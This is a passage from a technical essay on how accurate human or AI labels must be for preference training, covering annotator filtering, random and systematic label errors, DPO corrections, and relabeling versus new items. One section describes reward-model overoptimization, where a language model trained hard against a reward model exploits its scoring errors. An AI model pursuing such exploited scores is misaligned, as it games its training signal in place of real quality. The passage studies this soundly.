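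Besides the simulation with 31 workers, Li and Liu tried the method on three real datasets. In one, 31 workers answered 75 general-knowledge questions with four options each. In another, 35 workers matched terms in 50 sentences to the right Wikipedia pages. The last was the bird task, with 39 workers and 108 images. In each of 100 trials, the researchers picked ten items at random as test questions and used the rest to measure accuracy.

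The selected groups always had fewer than ten members, and usually no more than six on the Wikipedia task. When the budget allowed for many workers, a selected group gave more accurate labels than Dawid and Skene's algorithm did using as many top-ranked workers as possible. On the general-knowledge questions, that algorithm improved as the first few workers were added but got worse from about the tenth onward. Li and Liu attribute the decline to weaker workers distorting the algorithm's estimates of everyone's reliability.

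The optimal log-odds weights also did worse in some tests than simpler weights that rise linearly with accuracy. A worker who happens to get all ten test questions right has an estimated accuracy of 100%, so log-odds weighting would give their vote infinite weight.

These are leave-out comparisons on small tasks where every worker could answer every question. Nine people can't label a million preference pairs, so a developer who needs that many labels may have to keep weaker workers to finish.

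### Annotators who are worse than chance

Log-odds weights make a reliably wrong annotator as useful as a reliably right one, and Raykar and Yu's spammer score also treats the two alike. The score squares a value that is negative for an annotator who is usually wrong, so someone who is right on 20% of two-option items scores the same as someone who is right on 80%. An annotator who is wrong that often may have read the scale backward, and a developer can reverse their answers. Reversing the answers of someone who chose at random only produces more random answers. Dawid and Skene's algorithm reverses a usually wrong annotator's answers automatically, since the confusion matrix shows that their "good" usually means "bad".

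Before reversing anyone's answers, a developer needs good evidence that the person does worse than chance. About 5% of annotators who guess at random on ten two-option test questions will get two or fewer right, and they would look just like annotators who had the scale backward. Reversal also works fully only when there are two options. On a four-option question, as Li and Liu point out, an answer from someone who is always wrong rules out only one option.

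### Careful people who disagree with the majority

Methods based on agreement treat an unusual answer as a sign of poor work. But on questions of taste or offense, an unusual answer may be a sincere opinion. A developer who drops everyone who gives unusual answers will train the model only on the majority's view.

*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) describes CrowdTruth, a method that treats disagreement between workers as a possible sign that an item is ambiguous. In one task, workers read a tweet saying that Norway kills the most whales now that Japan has stopped, and had to decide whether it was about the event "Japan whaling and dolphin hunting". Careful people could answer either way.

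Yet CrowdTruth also has to remove spammers. It looks for them among workers whose agreement with others is more than one standard deviation from the norm, with some manual checks. If agreement scores followed a bell curve, about a sixth of workers in any crowd would fall that far below average, however careful they were.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested such filters on two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers by other checks. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 survey questions about their experiences. The researchers ranked the annotators with CrowdTruth, with a simple measure of agreement, and with MACE, a relative of Dawid and Skene's algorithm, then removed the lowest-ranked annotators a few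 at a time.

On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than simply assuming that nobody was a spammer. On the harmful-language data, MACE and the agreement measure beat that assumption, but they worked best when they removed only 2% to 4% of annotators. Once the filters removed more than about 5%, the average ratings moved away from those of the honest annotators, even though spammers actually made up 15% of annotators in one dataset and 19% in the other.

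The filters did badly partly because they check for the wrong behavior. Most of the spammers gave answers much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, which made them less random than honest raters. In tests with artificial spammers, all the filters could find people who clicked at random, but most missed people who always chose the most common answer. On a subjective task, someone who does that agrees with others fairly often, perhaps more often than a careful person with a minority view. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding other evidence, such as time spent and test questions with unambiguous answers. Two datasets are a narrow basis for a 5% limit, but the researchers looked at 22 and only those two met their requirements.

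Another approach is to check whether each annotator's answers are consistent. Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), in *ARTICLE*, did this for ratings of offensive comments. They showed a language model ten of an annotator's ratings and asked it to predict the rest. If the predictions were poor, they classed the annotator as inconsistent and removed them. One removed annotator had marked "Can't wait to see you guys" as offensive and a sexually explicit comment as inoffensive. Someone with unusual but stable views should pass, because the model can learn those views from the examples.

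The researchers then tested how well a model could predict the combined ratings of Democrats, of Republicans and of Independents, using F1, a score from 0 to 1. On one dataset, F1 for Democrats was 0.70 after this filter and 0.67 after CrowdTruth. On the other, it was 0.62 after this filter and 0.45 after CrowdTruth. The differences were similar for the other two groups. The filters also removed different people, and on the second dataset only about 18% of the annotators flagged by either filter were flagged by both.

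This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the filter removes people who are hard for a language model to predict, and the test then measures how easily a language model can predict those who remain. The filter removed about 30% of annotators from one dataset and 45% from the other, far more than Fleisig and colleagues would advise. It might also miss the spammers they found, because someone who always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can't reliably separate justified disagreement from real inconsistency, and they did not test whether a chatbot trained on the remaining ratings would be better.

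### Letting annotators skip items

Some bad labels come from good annotators who have to answer questions they can't judge, as happened with HH-RLHF pairs in which both responses were bad. Someone who knows the answer to 60% of two-option items and guesses on the rest will be right 80% of the time, and the data won't show which answers were guesses. With a skip button, the same person could leave the other 40% blank and be right on everything they answer.

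Workers who earn money for each answer have little reason to skip, so the payment has to change as well. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes a scheme that uses hidden test questions. Each correct answer to a test question multiplies the worker's payment, and each skip reduces it. *Optimal Crowdsourced Classification with a Reject Option in the Presence of Spammers* (Li and Varshney, 2017) discusses a version in which one wrong answer cuts the payment to the minimum. Suppose a correct answer multiplies the payment by 1.2, a skip multiplies it by 0.9, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. A worker can then expect to earn more by answering than by skipping only if they are more than 75% sure, because 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9.

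If honest workers skip what they don't know, those who answer more questions probably know more, so a developer could give their votes more weight. But this rule also gives the most weight to spammers who answer everything. Li and Varshney simulated a crowd of 50 with 14 spammers, half of whom answered all three questions at random while the other half skipped them all. Their solution gives less weight to people who skip nothing. If honest workers skip half the questions on average and are right on 75% of those they answer, the original rule gives someone who answers all three questions a third more weight than someone who answers two. The corrected rule gives the person who answers all three about 9% less weight than the person who answers two.

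The corrected rule was the most accurate in the simulations. The original rule was more accurate than a simple majority vote without skipping when there were few spammers, but less accurate when there were many.

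## How accurate a label must be before training on it pays

Combining several labels for the same item makes that item's label more accurate. Training also pools labels across items, so a model can learn the right answers from imperfect data even if each item has only one label. Whether a batch is worth using therefore depends on both the number and accuracy of its labels.

### Random errors cost data

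Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, picture a customs official who is learning to recognize smugglers. The official searches some travelers' luggage and then picks the rule that best fits the results from a list of candidates, one of which is exactly right. Each search gives the wrong result with probability η, whoever the traveler is. A rule that is wrong about a share d of travelers will disagree with this share of the results:

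disagreement = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The right rule has a d of zero, so it disagrees with a share η of the results. If η is below 50%, every other rule disagrees more often. With enough searches, the best-fitting rule is therefore still the right one.

Errors do make the right rule harder to pick out. If every search is correct, a rule that is wrong about 10% of travelers disagrees with 10% of the results, while the right rule disagrees with none. If 20% of searches are wrong, the figures are 26% and 20%, and if 40% are wrong, they are 42% and 40%. The gap has shrunk from 10 points to 2. Chance variation in a sample falls only with the square root of its size, so a gap one-fifth as wide takes about 25 times as many searches to detect. For labels with accuracy p, which is 1 − η, the gap shrinks by a factor of 2p − 1 and the amount of data needed grows by a factor of

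1 / (2p − 1)²

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) extended this to cases where even the best classifier is sometimes wrong. Suppose a classifier sorts responses into good and bad, and a certain kind of response is good 70% of the time. The best classifier calls that kind good. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, 62% of these responses are labeled good. That is still a majority, so the best classifier for the flipped labels also calls them good.

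Labels that are right more than half the time can still mislead a model if one kind of error is more common than the other. Suppose 70% of the responses to a prompt are good, and annotators reject 40% of good responses and accept 10% of bad ones. Only 45% of the responses are then labeled "good", so a model fitted to the labels would learn to reject them. It would accept only responses with a better than 80% chance of being good. Collecting more labels would not fix this, but Natarajan and colleagues show that reweighting them does. Here, each "good" label should count for 0.65 and each "bad" label for 0.35. The amount of data needed then depends on Youden's index, J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. J is 0.5 here, and it equals 2p − 1 when the error rates are the same.

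### What a cheap label is worth

The 1/(2p − 1)² rule converts labels of any accuracy into a number of perfect ones.

| Accuracy | Labels worth one perfect label | Break-even price, as a share of a perfect label's |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.2 | 81% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 64% |
| 80% | 2.8 | 36% |
| 75% | 4 | 25% |
| 70% | 6.3 | 16% |
| 60% | 25 | 4% |
| 55% | 100 | 1% |

The last column shows how to compare labels by price when the budget is fixed. If cheap labels are a tenth of the price, a developer can buy ten of them instead of one perfect label. Ten labels at 75% accuracy are worth 2.5 perfect ones, so the cheap labels are the better purchase. At 60% accuracy, ten are worth only 0.4 of a perfect label. The break-even accuracy at that price is about 66%, or about 63% if the expensive labels are only 90% accurate.

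At the prices Lambert gives, an AI label can cost a thousandth as much as an expert label, which makes the break-even accuracy about 52%. Almost any AI judge is more accurate than that on ordinary questions. An argument against AI labels therefore has to be based on systematic errors, which the break-even rule does not account for.

These figures are guides, because they come from bounds on how much data is enough, and real training may need more or less. Perfect labels can be worth far more than the table suggests. Suppose the customs official has 1,000 candidate rules and wants to be 98% sure of finding one that is right about at least 80% of travelers. Angluin and Laird's guarantee requires about 1,600 searches if each is 80% accurate and about 14,400 if each is 60% accurate, the same ninefold difference as in the table. About 55 perfect searches are enough, because a single contradiction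 rules out a candidate.

Some models also handle random errors much worse than the rule implies. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) describes a result by Long and Servedio that, with many standard training losses, random label errors can leave a linear classifier performing close to random guessing. A linear classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary. The rule also assumes that each label goes to a new item, so the calculation changes if a developer can buy several labels for the same item.

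### Flipped labels shrink preference margins

Preference pairs add a complication, because the reward model learns how much better one response is as well as which one is better. Suppose that careful annotators would prefer response A to response B with probability s, and that a share η of labels is then flipped at random. A label favors A if the annotator preferred A and nothing flipped it, or preferred B and something did. The probability is

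(1 − η)s + η(1 − s) = η + (1 − 2η)s

If s is 0.9 and η is 0.2, the result is 0.74. A is still more likely to win, and flipping never reverses which response is favored as long as η is below 0.5. But the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula is the log-odds of this probability, and the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

Large gaps shrink the most. With 20% of labels flipped, a pair with an s of 0.6 keeps 59% of its gap, while a pair with an s of 0.99 keeps 29%. No pair can have a gap above 1.39, however obvious the better answer is, because at most 80% of its labels can favor that answer. A dangerous answer and a clumsy one may therefore end up with more similar scores than they should.

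Random errors narrow the gap between two responses, which also keeps the trained language model closer to the starting model. Perfect optimization multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(gap/β), where β is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halving every gap therefore has the same effect as doubling β. With β at 0.1, halving a gap of half a point cuts the multiplier from 148 to 12.

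A developer could lower β to compensate, but this would also magnify errors in the scores. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) points out that an estimation error reverses the ranking of two responses only if it exceeds the margin between them. When flipped labels narrow the margins, smaller errors can reverse a ranking, so the developer needs more data to keep the errors small.

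If the developer knows the flip rate, a corrected loss can restore the gap. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) starts with the usual loss for the given label and subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the given label's loss minus 0.33 times the opposite label's loss. Averaged over correct and flipped labels, this equals the loss on clean labels, so the gap returns to 2.20. Conservative DPO instead softens the training target. If a developer sets it to 20% on these already flipped labels, the gap shrinks further, from 1.05 to 0.59.

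The correction can't restore the information lost to flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data as DPO needs with clean labels, where η is the flip rate. This matches the earlier rule and comes to 2.8 times as much data at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as much at 40%. The proof covers a simplified kind of language model whose starting version already produces a wide enough range of responses.

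### How much noise preference optimization can take

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derived bounds for DPO and related methods without any correction. Their analysis covers training that stops after a limited number of steps, as it usually does in practice. They treat the model's internal representations of the prompts as two clusters of points on a sphere, one for each preferred answer. If the clusters are far enough apart, the trained model picks the right answer for nearly all new prompts as long as the flip rate η satisfies

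η ≤ 1/2 − C × ((2 + γ) / γ) × √(log N / N)

Here N is the number of preference pairs, γ measures how tight the clusters are, and C is a constant. With four times as much data, the flip rate can be about twice as close to 50%. Loosening the clusters by reducing γ from 2 to 0.5 means the flip rate must stay 2.5 times as far from 50%, which takes roughly six times as much data to offset. As the flip rate approaches 50%, the share of wrong choices rises toward one half in nearly a straight line.

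Im and Li also consider uncertain feedback, where annotators make more mistakes on close calls. The probability of choosing the better response is σ(gap/ω), so a larger ω means more uncertainty. With ω at 2, annotators label a pair with a gap of 2.20 correctly 75% of the time, but a pair with a gap of 0.4 only 55% of the time. The bounds are almost the same as for an equivalent rate of random flips, but the effect on the rewards is more even because an ω of 2 halves every gap exactly.

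To check the theory, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of statements from Anthropic's evaluations and flipped up to half of the labels. One set concerned willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between agents that cannot communicate, and another concerned a desire to remove safety precautions. The model's representations of statements that expressed the trait and statements that didn't were more than three times as far apart in the first set as in the second, and its accuracy on the first set stayed high at higher flip rates. A smaller model separated the statements less and was less robust to flipped labels, while an instruction-tuned model was better in both respects. The label accuracy needed therefore depends partly on the model being trained. These tests measured only whether the model could pick the better of two answers, and a model can do that well while writing poor answers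 of its own.

### Why a free label should not hurt

An ideal learner that knows how accurate a label is cannot expect to lose by seeing it for free. I. J. Good gave the best-known proof of this, for evidence in general, in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes earlier versions by Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson. The learner keeps its original choice unless the evidence makes another option look better, so by its own estimate any change is an improvement.

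Suppose a learner is 70% sure that response A is better than B, then sees a label that is right 80% of the time. If the label favors B, the probability that A is better falls to 37%, so the learner switches to B. Over many such cases, it will be right 80% of the time instead of 70%. A label that is right 60% of the time would leave the probability that A is better at 61% or higher, so the learner would stay with A and be right 70% of the time, as it would without the label. If it simply copied the label, it would be right only 60% of the time.

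The learner only has to know what the label is, not believe it. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, shows that the result holds even if the learner is unsure of what it observed. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result can fail for a learner with imprecise beliefs. A developer might be in that position if they will say only that a vendor's accuracy is between 40% and 80%. A vote for A would be evidence against A at 40% accuracy and strong evidence for it at 80%.

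### How training loses anyway

Ordinary training gives every label equal weight, so it does not meet the conditions of Good's proof. Suppose a developer has 1,000 careful labels that are 95% accurate, which are worth 810 perfect ones. Adding 1,000 cheap labels that are 65% accurate lowers the accuracy of the whole set to 80%, and the 2,000 labels together are worth only 720 perfect ones. With the best weights, they would be worth 900. The table shows how these values, measured in perfect labels, change with the size of the cheap batch.

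| Labels at 65% added | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 810 |
| 1,000 | 720 | 900 |
| 2,000 | 750 | 990 |
| 3,000 | 810 | 1,080 |
| 9,000 | 1,296 | 1,620 |

The pattern is the same as when weak votes are added to a strong annotator's. Compared with leaving them out, cheap labels break even at about 72.5% accuracy for the first few, 69% for a batch as large as the careful set, and 65% for a batch three times as large. Labels that are 75% accurate would therefore help at any batch size, even though they narrow the reward gap.

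A wrong estimate of reliability can do as much damage as no estimate. The learner in the earlier example would also fall to 60% if it believed the weaker label was 80% accurate. Assuming too many errors is also risky. If a developer applies Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for 20% flips to labels with no flips, a pair that annotators prefer 90% of the time in one direction gets a corrected probability of 117%. No finite gap can match that, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the flip rate by cross-validation, trying several values and testing each on held-out data.

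Systematic errors are worse, because more data does not remove them. In the earlier example, annotators are 75% accurate overall but usually wrong on a misleading fifth of items. If their errors were random, a model with enough data could learn the right answer everywhere. Because the errors are systematic, it would learn the wrong answer on that fifth if it could distinguish those items from the rest. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves more generally that when errors depend on the item, no method can guarantee an error rate below a floor proportional to the amount of noise.

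The worst case is an adversary who chooses which examples to corrupt. Angluin and Laird cite a proof by Kearns and Li that learning is then impossible if the share of corrupted examples is as large as the error rate the developer will accept. A developer who needs a model to be 95% accurate could not train it if 5% of the examples were corrupted this way, but could if almost 50% had random errors. Ordinary annotators' errors are presumably somewhere between random and adversarial.

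Better training methods cannot correct for label errors using the labels alone. *Label Noise* (2024) finds that treating every label as correct is close to the best strategy in the worst case, even when errors depend on the item. To do much better, a developer needs more information, such as gold labels or a good guess about what causes the errors.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) flipped labels according to features of the responses, such as length, and trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, with DPO. On a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, the trained model's answers beat those of the model before preference training 87% of the time when no labels were flipped. With 10% flipped, they won only 34% of the time, so preference training made the answers worse even though 90% of the labels were unchanged. The model could still tell chosen from rejected responses 93.5%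 of the time. This collapse did not occur on another dataset, UltraFeedback, where the trained model's answers won at least 56% of the time even with 40% of labels flipped.

Xu and colleagues' own method estimates a separate flip rate for each pair. A label with an estimated flip rate of 50% has no effect on training, and one with a higher rate can make training favor the opposite answer. With 10% of labels flipped on the first dataset, the method's win rate was 89%. The test favored the method because the researchers generated the flips with the same kind of formula that the method uses to detect them.

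Good's argument also requires the evidence to be free, but a label takes money and computing time even if the annotator charges nothing. Someone has to write the prompt, generate the responses and train on the pair. Suppose these steps cost 50 cents per pair, a cheap label costs 10 cents, and a perfect one costs $1. The totals are then 60 cents and $1.50, so the cheap pair costs 40% as much as the perfect one instead of 10%. This raises the break-even accuracy from 66% to about 82%, so a cheap label that is 75% accurate goes from being better value than a perfect one to being worse value.

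The last problem comes from how strongly developers optimize the language model against the reward model. If 1,000 equally good responses receive scores whose random errors have a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring response will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average, because it is the one with the largest error in its favor. Training that favors high scores more strongly also favors such errors more. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that as a model moves away from its starting point, its true quality rises at first, then levels off or falls.

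Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits this process. They measure how far training moves the model with a quantity called KL divergence, K, which is zero if the model's response probabilities have not changed. With M comparisons, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly in proportion to

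√(min(K, log M))

Training beyond a K of about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, risks exploiting the reward model's errors without any further gain in quality. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit only from about 6.4 to 12.6, and the achievable gain by only about 40%.

To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of true quality and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences. They then picked the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 responses to each prompt. The best true quality they could reach followed the predicted curve closely. The fit was slightly less close when they added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, more often on close pairs.

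A rough calculation suggests why large datasets can remain useful despite so many random errors. If 40% of 300,000 labels were flipped, the full set would be worth 12,000 perfect labels under the price rule. The data would lose 96% of its value, but log M would fall only from 12.6 to 9.4, and the achievable gain would fall by only about 14%. By the same logic, the developer would have to stop optimizing sooner.

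In Aouad and colleagues' theory, further optimization would not lower quality if each score were the response's correct expected quality given all the labels, because a higher average score would then always mean higher average quality. Such scores would be pulled toward the average where there was little evidence. Ordinary reward models do not reliably make this adjustment, so a few wrong labels on an unusual kind of response can give it a high score, and training then pushes the model toward such responses.

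## Many cheap labels or fewer careful ones on the same budget

The price rule in the last section assumes that every label goes to a new item. With a fixed budget, a developer could instead buy several labels for each of fewer items, or pay for fewer but more careful labels. Several research groups have compared these options on the same budget by training a model on the labels from each and measuring its accuracy.

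### When to label an item again

If workers are right 75% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 84.4% of the time. By the price rule, the majority label is worth 1.9 single labels, but it costs as much as three. If new items are free, the developer does better to label three items once each than one item three times. This holds for any worker accuracy above 50%.

New items usually cost money to prepare. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010) points out that with cheap crowd labor, preparing an item can cost considerably more than labeling it. If preparing an item costs as much as c labels, the total cost is c + 3 labels when it is labeled three times and c + 1 when it is labeled once. The table shows how expensive an item must be before three labels are the better purchase.

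| Worker accuracy | Accuracy of a majority of three | Value in single labels | Break-even price of an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 2.2 | 0.7 labels |
| 75% | 84.4% | 1.9 | 1.2 labels |
| 90% | 97.2% | 1.4 | 4.1 labels |
| 95% | 99.3% | 1.2 | 9 labels |

In the last section's example, a preference pair cost 50 cents to prepare and a cheap label cost 10 cents. Because a pair costs as much as five labels, a developer whose workers are right 75% of the time should label each pair three times. If a label cost $1, twice as much as a pair, the developer should label each pair once and buy more pairs.

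Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, tested this trade-off on 12 datasets with known answers. They simulated workers' errors by flipping labels at random, then trained decision trees, which classify an item by checking its features one at a time. In one test, workers were right 60% of the time and an item cost as much as three labels, so an item with five labels cost twice as much as an item with one. By the price rule, a majority of five at that accuracy is worth 3.3 single labels, so five labels per item should be the better buy. As predicted, for the same money, trees trained on majority labels were more accurate than trees trained on single labels on 11 of the datasets and tied on the other.

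Relabeling sometimes worked better than labeling new items even when the new items themselves cost nothing, which the price rule can't explain. On a mushroom dataset, with workers who were right 60% of the time, buying more labels for the same 100 items produced a better decision tree than labeling new items. When workers were right 80% of the time and there were only 50 items to relabel, labeling new items worked better.

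The type of model seems to account for much of this. *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2014) gives the example of learning who counts as a senior citizen from people's ages. A model that can only choose one cutoff age will put it near 65 even if many labels are wrong, and labels for new people help it find the exact age. A model that can treat every age separately will copy each wrong label, so accurate labels help it more than labels for new people.

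Lin and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on 12 real datasets, with simulated workers who were right 55% of the time. Relabeling worked better only on the five datasets with at least 100 features, where even a linear classifier is flexible enough to fit labeling errors. With decision trees, relabeling nearly always worked better, but the trees were less accurate than the linear classifiers. A developer who finds that relabeling helps a lot might therefore gain more by changing how the model trains.

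In simulations, relabeling helped most when workers were right about 65% to 75% of the time. Three votes raise an accuracy of 55% by only 2.5 points, and workers who are 95% accurate need little correction. Relabeling also did best on small budgets, because random errors average out across items once there are enough of them. Single labels overtook relabeling at a budget of about 60,000 labels when workers were 75% accurate, and at about 4,000 when they were 55% accurate.

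It isn't clear where language models fall. They are flexible enough to memorize wrong labels, but developers usually stop preference training after a limited number of steps, so the models have less opportunity to do so.

### Choosing which items to relabel

A developer can collect more labels for some items than for others. Sameki and Lai (2019) built a system that predicts how many workers each item needs. It assigned one worker to one tweet and seven to another.

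Sheng and colleagues found that the obvious approach of relabeling the items with the most evenly split votes wastes labels. If workers are right 60% of the time and an item has 600 votes for one answer and 400 for the other, the majority answer is almost certainly right, but the item keeps getting more votes because the split is still fairly even. Meanwhile, an item with three identical votes is never rechecked, even though those votes have a 23% chance of being wrong.

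Their better method chooses items for extra labels based on the number of votes, how the votes split, and how unsure a model trained on the labels is about the item. They gave every item three labels and then compared ways of spending the rest of the budget, using workers who were right 60% of the time. Spreading the extra labels evenly gave an average accuracy of 73.7%. Choosing items by their votes alone gave 76.4%, choosing by the model's uncertainty alone gave 78.8%, and combining the two gave 79.5%.

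More recent work has found similar gains with neural networks. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Forhad and Shi, 2026) studied active learning, which uses the model's uncertainty to choose the next items to label. When 30% of labels were wrong, active learning did worse than picking items at random, probably because errors on the most informative items do the most damage. The researchers then set aside a fifth of the labeling budget to recheck suspicious labels.

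They also tested systematic errors on a dataset of handwritten digits, where the simulated annotator confused particular pairs, such as 1 and 7. After 50 rounds, the network reached 84.9% accuracy with their method, 74.2% with random rechecking, and 70.1% when the whole budget went to new images. But rechecking could help only because the simulated annotator had a new chance to be right each time, whereas a person who misreads a certain 7 as a 1 may well do so again.

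The opposite approach is to plan many labels per item and cancel those that seem unnecessary. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) used records from a professional labeling platform, where 94 annotators had answered six questions about each of 32,741 image crops from street scenes, such as whether the object was a human being. Each question about a crop had between five and 12 answers, about 5.3 on average.

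The researchers replayed these records in order. After the first 36 hours, a statistical model estimated the chance that each upcoming answer would disagree with the final majority, based on the annotator, the image and the question. They canceled an assignment if that chance was high and the question already had at least three answers, few of which disagreed. They updated the model every hour. This removed 35% of the answers, about 92 hours of work, and left more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged. Canceling the same number of answers at random changed more labels.

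This is good evidence that the platform was paying for many answers that made no difference, but it doesn't show that the labels were right, because the standard was the majority vote. The method cancels answers that are likely to disagree, so an annotator who would have corrected a shared mistake may never get the chance. The cuts were also uneven, with nine of 87 annotators losing more than half their work. Liao and colleagues didn't train a model on the labels, so the platform might have done better still by labeling more images once or twice each.

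### Rating workers with one label per item

The comparisons so far mostly assume that all workers are equally accurate. If they aren't, repeated labels also help by showing who often disagrees with the others. With only one label per item, Dawid and Skene's algorithm rates every worker as perfect.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, found a way around this, which is to compare each worker with the model in training. Their algorithm works as follows:

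1. Train the model on the labels as they are.
2. Have the model predict the label of every training item.
3. Treat the predictions as correct, and calculate each worker's confusion matrix from them.
4. For each item, use the matrix of the worker who labeled it to calculate the probability of each possible true label.
5. Train the model again, counting each possible label in proportion to its probability.

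Steps 2 to 5 can be repeated, but training the model twice was enough in their experiments.

Suppose the first model is right about 80% of yes-or-no items, and its mistakes are unrelated to the workers' mistakes. A perfect worker agrees with it 80% of the time, and a worker who guesses agrees 50%. In the next round, a "yes" from the perfect worker counts as 80% yes and 20% no. A "yes" from the guesser counts equally for both answers, so it has no effect. The perfect worker's estimated accuracy starts too low but rises as the model improves.

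The method of Khetan and colleagues softens labels much as conservative DPO does, except that the amount depends on the worker. For a worker who is right 60% of the time, it gives the chosen answer a weight of 0.6 and the other answer a weight of 0.4. It is also steadier than the correction by Natarajan and colleagues, which uses weights of 3 and −2 for the same worker. Those weights grow without limit in size as accuracy approaches 50%.

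The algorithm requires a record of who gave each label, and each worker has to label many items. The model must also not memorize the wrong labels, because a model that reproduces every label agrees perfectly with every worker. Like Dawid and Skene's algorithm, this one fails when most workers share an error, because the model learns the error too.

Khetan and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the trained model's error. For a fixed number of yes-or-no labels from equally accurate workers, the limit is proportional to

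√r / (1 − 2β)

where r is the number of labels per item and β is the average weight that the algorithm gives to the wrong answer. If workers are right 82.5% of the time, β is 2 × 0.825 × 0.175 = 0.289 with one label per item, and the formula gives 2.37. With three labels per item, β falls to 0.136 and the formula gives 2.38. The two options are therefore about equal at 82.5%, and if workers are more accurate than that, labeling each item once has the lowest limit.

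The 82.5% threshold comes more from the proof's limit on error than from how workers behave. With one label per item, that limit grows in proportion to 1/(2p − 1)², where p is worker accuracy, while the price rule implies growth in proportion to only 1/(2p − 1). With the slower growth, single labels would be better at any accuracy above 50%, as they are in the earlier calculation when new items are free. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a developer whose workers are 75% accurate needs several labels per item.

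The experiments support this. Khetan and colleagues simulated 100 workers labeling CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten categories. About a fifth of the workers were always right and the rest guessed, so on average only 28% of labels were right. On a fixed budget, Khetan and colleagues' algorithm did best with one label per image. Dawid and Skene's algorithm improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five, even though this meant fewer images, but it never did as well. The result was the same on ImageNet, with 1,000 simulated workers and a budget of 1.2 million labels.

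The most useful test used real workers' answers from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. About nine workers had looked at each photo and said which of 80 kinds of object it contained. Khetan and colleagues trained models on these raw answers for 35,000 photos and used the dataset's final labels as the truth. The scores are F1, where 1 is perfect.

| Training labels | F1 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.433 |
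| Dawid and Skene's algorithm | 0.447 |
| Khetan and colleagues' algorithm | 0.451 |
| Final MS-COCO labels | 0.512 |

The researchers then limited the budget to 35,000 sets of answers and compared one to seven workers per photo. One worker per photo was best. The table also shows that even with nine workers per photo, the best algorithm closed less than a quarter of the gap between majority voting and the final labels. A likely reason is that people tend to overlook the same objects.

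Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, got nearly the opposite result. On handwritten digits with random label errors, neural networks trained on majority labels did better than those trained on single labels. The best number of labels per image was five when 20% or 40% of labels were wrong, 11 when 60% were wrong, and 15 when 80% were wrong. With 80% wrong, networks trained on one or three labels per image learned nothing.

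This conflicts with Khetan and colleagues less than it seems. The experiment used only 60,000 images, and the best network at a 20% error rate took about 63 million labels to reach its highest accuracy. All the networks therefore trained on the same images repeatedly, with new labels each time. The experiment mostly compared combining each image's labels before training with letting the network average them during training.

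Their poker experiment is harder to dismiss. A network predicted which of two hands was more likely to win, and each label came from dealing the last two cards and seeing which hand won. Although new hands were freely available, networks trained on one deal per hand learned quickly at first but peaked at a lower accuracy than those trained on several. Labels for evenly matched hands were close to coin flips, much like labels for two nearly equal responses. Bertram and colleagues deliberately used no other method to handle noisy labels, so other training settings might have narrowed the difference.

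### Mixing cheap and careful labels

Dividing accuracy by price is a poor way to choose among annotators who differ in both. Gao and Saar-Tsechansky (2021), in *Cost-Accuracy Aware Adaptive Labeling for Active Learning*, point out that a coin-flipper who charges $1 scores 0.5, the same as a perfect annotator who charges $2. They instead divide 2p − 1, where p is accuracy, by the square root of the price, which ranks annotators in the same order as the price rule. In their example, three annotators are right 83%, 73% and 66% of the time and charge $3, $2 and $1. Accuracy per dollar ranks the cheapest first, while their measure ranks the most expensive first.

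A developer can also buy both kinds of label. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, looked for the best mix when a careful label cost $1 and a weak one cost 10 cents. The prices were invented. The careful labels were the known answers to benchmark questions, which the researchers had turned into yes-or-no form, and the weak ones came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small language model. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the weak labels and then on the careful ones. These are the best results for each budget, averaged over three tasks on which guessing would score 50%:

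| Budget | Weak labels, as a share of all labels | Approximate share of the money | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 50% | 77% |
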